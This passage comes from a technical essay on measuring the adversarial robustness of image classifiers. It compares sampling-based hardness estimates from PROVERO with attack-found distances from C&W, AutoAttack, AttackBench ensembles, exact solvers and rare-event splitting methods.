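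Hardness probably has much less random error. On a flat boundary, PROVERO's tolerance changes the hardness by only about 7%. If hardness varies between images as much as attack distances do, its reliability is above 0.99, unless the search over ε was coarse.

We can also use the formula to calculate how unreliable C&W would have to be to explain the low coefficients by itself. For VGG19, a true correlation of 1 would require an attack reliability of 0.53. If the true distances have a standard deviation of three quarters of their mean, as Sutton and colleagues found for attack distances on one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the attack's errors would need a standard deviation of about 70% of the mean distance. For Inception-v3, the figure is about 130%. With errors that large, the attack would be close to failing outright on some images. This is possible with a fixed budget, but the errors would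 be far larger than those researchers have measured where they could check.

### How close attacks come to the nearest error

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared attack results with exact distances on networks small enough for an exact solver. They trained nine networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, each with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and took roughly 2,300 test images from each dataset. On every image they ran six gradient attacks, including PGD, C&W and DeepFool, and a seventh method that added uniform noise, then kept the nearest misclassified input that any of them found. They computed the exact L∞ distance with Tjeng and colleagues' solver, which took most of the 45,000 processor-core hours used.

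The pool's distances exceeded the exact ones by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10, or 4.7% and 2.0% with faster settings. The overshoot was also predictable, which matters more for a correlation than its average size. A straight line fitted to the pool's distances and the exact ones had an average R² of at least 0.99 on both datasets. If that R² is treated as the reliability of the pool's distances, measurement error would reduce a true correlation of 0.90 to no less than 0.895.

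Dropping both the uniform noise and the one-step FGSM attack from the pool changed R² by about 0.001. So noise adds almost nothing to an estimate of the exact distance when a tester already has good attacks, even on small images (at most 3,072 values).

These results are encouraging about attacks, but they come from easy conditions. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver reached no definite answer, and the attacks may do worse on those. Results can also be less steady with a smaller pool of attacks. Three attacks (C&W and two others) had an average R² of 0.935 on CIFAR-10 with the slow settings and 0.993 with the faster ones, so extra computation didn't guarantee a better estimate.

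Marro and Lombardi released the experiment's networks, together with the adversarial examples that the solver and the attacks found, as a dataset called UG100. Running PROVERO on these networks and correlating hardness with ε_min itself would remove attack error from the correlation, at least in L∞ and at small scale, but nobody seems to have done it.

No such check exists for ImageNet networks. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an error within a given distance of an image is NP-complete, so no known method is both exact and fast on every network. Researchers instead compare attacks with one another.

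The largest comparison, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025), tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Each could use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, in total, across forward passes (which compute the output) and backward passes (which compute the gradient). The benchmark for each image was the smallest perturbation that any attack had found, and each attack's score measured how close it came to this benchmark over the whole range of ε. An attack that matches the benchmark on every image scores 100%, and one that finds no successful perturbation in that range scores 0%.

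On four ImageNet networks, one of them an undefended ResNet-50, the best L2 attack scored 98.6% and the best L∞ attack 99.2%. But the same attack could score high or low depending on the implementation. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 95.9% in L2 on ImageNet in one library and 36.2% in the original code. The two versions used different loss functions by default. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations measured in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), APGD scored 90.9% in the original code and 26% in another library. That library defaults to five random starts instead of one, which used up the allotted passes too early.

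This gives some reason to doubt the distances in the PROVERO experiment, which came from CleverHans. No CleverHans implementation is among the five best attacks for any norm on either dataset. No library's version of C&W is on those lists either, but the comparison put C&W at a disadvantage. Its default is often 10,000 steps for each value of its constant c, and Cinà and colleagues limited the whole search to 2,000 passes. Some libraries' versions also use two backward passes where one would be enough.

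A low score doesn't necessarily mean low reliability, since *AttackBench* also penalises overshoot that is the same on every image.

### AutoAttack and what has overtaken it

AutoAttack, the standard evaluation behind the RobustBench leaderboard, runs two versions of APGD with different loss functions, then FAB, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, then Square, a random search that needs no gradients. Combining them makes it less likely that a defence will look strong only because one attack failed.

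Like PGD, AutoAttack tests one ε at a time, so measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example requires either running it at many values of ε or using attacks that minimise that distance directly.

Scionis and colleagues took the second route in July 2026, starting from a pool of such minimum-distance attacks, some with random restarts or a chosen wrong label. They used a greedy algorithm to set the number of passes for each attack, at each step making the change with the largest gain per extra pass. They built the ensembles on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, the L2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 12 of the 13 networks over the whole range of ε, and the L∞ ensemble did so on 10.

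In L2, the difference between AutoAttack and the ensemble on ImageNet is large enough to matter. At a bound of 3, one defended network had 20.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. In L∞ at the standard bound, AutoAttack was still ahead by 0.2 percentage points on average, probably because researchers have spent years refining L∞ attacks.

The stronger attack, however, barely changed how the networks ranked. In the published L2 accuracies, the ten ImageNet networks have the same order under AutoAttack and under the ensemble, except for two neighbours that swap places by one or two images in a thousand. The rank correlation is 0.99. Random errors on single images mostly cancel in a network's average, and the systematic errors here were similar enough across networks to leave the order almost unchanged.

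The choice of ε mattered much more. When Scionis and colleagues varied AutoAttack's L∞ bound, each of the ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places in the ranking. On CIFAR-10 in L2, 17 of 20 networks moved at least five places. AutoAttack's ranking therefore depends on ε, so there is no single AutoAttack ranking for checking whether hardness ranks networks correctly. The fairer comparison is with the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, which Scionis and colleagues use for their own ranking. That area equals the mean attack-found distance if images that the network already mislabels count as zero.

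Their figures also weaken the case that measuring hardness takes less compute than running attacks. The largest ensemble uses 12,000 passes per image, whereas a single "Yes" from PROVERO takes about 177,000. Even though backward passes take more compute than forward passes, a tester with white-box access can run one of the best available attacks with less compute than one sampling query.

All the attacks in the ensembles follow gradients, so they could all miss the same errors on a network that masks its gradients. Scionis and colleagues list this as a limitation.

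### Catching an attack that fails

A tester can check an attack by planting an error for it to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this separately for each image:

1. Keep the whole network except its last layer.
2. Draw random points well inside the ε-ball and others on its surface.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart, and skip the image if it can't do so perfectly.
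4. Run the original attack on the modified network. The points on the surface now count as errors, so an attack that finds none is too weak.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack used passes. If these succeed too, the test was too easy to prove much.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two after looking at them more closely. Earlier work had offered only passive warning signs, such as gradients that vanish during the attack.

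The test works image by image, so it could have shown whether PGD or C&W was failing on particular photographs in the PROVERO experiment. It would not have measured overshoot, because the planted errors lie at distance ε and an attack passes if it finds any error within ε, even if another error is much closer.

### Lowering the threshold

The main choice in sampling is the threshold θ. Baluta and colleagues measured hardness only at θ = 0.001. A smaller θ makes the test stricter, so the measured radius shrinks towards the distance at which an attacker would cross the decision boundary.

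It shrinks slowly. The table covers a 224 × 224 colour image in L2, using the half-space model and two departures from it mentioned earlier: ten equally near boundaries at right angles to one another, and a boundary that curves equally in every direction with a radius of 79,000 times ε_min. The last column gives the minimum time plain sampling needs to certify one radius with 99% confidence, assuming no errors occur and each sample takes 0.003 seconds.

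| θ | Hardness ÷ ε_min, one flat boundary | Same, ten boundaries | Shift in the boundary's distance from curvature | Plain sampling, one radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 126 | 104 | 10% | 14 seconds |
| 10^−6 | 82 | 75 | 4% | 4 hours |
| 10^−12 | 55 | 53 | 2% | 440 years |

Making θ a billion times smaller cuts the ratio by a little more than half. θ would have to be near 10^−330 to bring hardness down to ten times ε_min.

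If every image had one flat boundary, the ratio of hardness to ε_min would already be constant, so any gain in the correlation has to come from images that depart from this case. At θ = 10^−3, an image with ten equally near classes has a hardness 17% lower than an image with one, although both have the same ε_min. At θ = 10^−12, the difference is only 4%, and the effect of curvature falls to about a fifth of its size at 10^−3. Narrow regions of error also start to matter at the lower threshold. A wedge that covers a millionth of all directions around the image is too small to affect hardness at θ = 10^−3 but can affect it at 10^−12.

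A smaller θ should therefore probably raise the correlation if nearby classes, curvature or narrow wedges lowered it, but it will have no effect if the cause was C&W's overshoot. Measuring the same images with both thresholds, and with both an old and a new attack, would distinguish these explanations, but no published experiment has done this on an ImageNet network.

### Counting errors too rare to sample

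Plain sampling, where the tester waits for errors to appear, is impractical at θ = 10^−12. *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) points out that the number of samples this method needs for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the probability being estimated.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. The basic idea dates from a 1951 study of particles passing through matter. The method needs a score s for every point, here the network's output for the strongest wrong label minus its output for the correct label. The score is negative when the network classifies the point correctly and reaches zero at an error.

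1. Draw N random points from the ε-ball and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of the points reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N points again.
4. Move each copy many times by small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or drops below the level. This spreads the copies out over the region above the level.
5. Repeat from the second step with a new, higher level.
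6. When the level reaches zero, multiply together the shares that survived each round.

If each of 12 rounds keeps a tenth of the points and 30% of the last set are errors, the estimated density is 0.1¹² × 0.3, or 3 × 10^−13. When an image has no errors in the ball, the levels would keep rising indefinitely, so the program stops once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

On a small network for predicting vehicle collisions, formal verification had already shown which of 500 properties the network could violate. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that had one, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling used ten billion points per property, which took about three minutes, and missed eight violations. On CIFAR-100, with a DenseNet of about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate. At radii where errors were common enough for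 both methods to work, their estimates agreed, but plain sampling took about an hour.

For rarer errors, the only check on the estimate is whether it settles as the number of steps in each round grows. Webb and colleagues needed more steps on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which has about a quarter as many values per image. A 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. With the 300 points and up to 2,000 steps that they used for the DenseNet, reaching 10^−12 would take about seven million passes, or six hours at 0.003 seconds each. That is far less than 440 years, but it covers only one radius for one image, and 2,000 steps may well be too few.

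An error in the density causes a much smaller relative error in hardness. On a flat boundary, a tenfold error in a density of 10^−12 changes the hardness by only about 5%, while the same error at 10^−3 changes it by between 17% and 33%. A rough rare-event estimate could therefore rank images well if it isn't wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Splitting could miss a small pocket of errors without any warning. The surviving points concentrate where the correct label's lead shrinks over a broad area. If the surroundings of a small pocket look normal, there may be no survivors near it in the early rounds, and then the later rounds will never reach it. Baluta and colleagues note that splitting, unlike PROVERO, doesn't come with a guarantee at a confidence level that the user sets.

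Webb and colleagues warn that their method may miss the closest error. In one experiment they set the floor at e^−250, about 10^−109. Even this floor would correspond to roughly 17 times ε_min on a flat boundary in ImageNet's dimensions.

Splitting also needs more access than PROVERO, because it uses the network's scores and not only its labels. In theory, it is unbiased only if those scores vary continuously. If a defence rounded its outputs, or a service returned only a label, splitting would have no gradual change in score to guide its points. It resembles an attack in this respect, since both work by reducing the correct label's lead over the others.

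### Using gradients to find rare errors

Using gradients would make the resemblance closer. Webb and colleagues suggest replacing the random steps with ones that follow the gradient, which should spread the points out in fewer steps. *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* makes the same case for rare-event problems in general. On an ImageNet photograph, Tit and colleagues found failures only with methods that used gradients, which suggests that gradients may be necessary for large images. Yet in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described the probability of error under noise as generally intractable to compute directly.

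Engineers who study structural reliability have the same problem with simulation programs that provide no gradients. In *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation*, Eshra and Papakonstantinou (2025) first search for failures, then explore from there with random steps designed to work in high dimensions. A similar method could work for classifiers with only black-box access, but this one was built for engineering systems, and an image with 150,528 values would be a severe test of it.

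A tester who has gradients has little reason to estimate ε_min from rare errors. An attack ensemble gives a distance directly in 12,000 passes, along with an adversarial example that proves an error exists at that distance. A gradient-guided estimate of error density is worth computing only for someone who wants to know how often noise causes an error.
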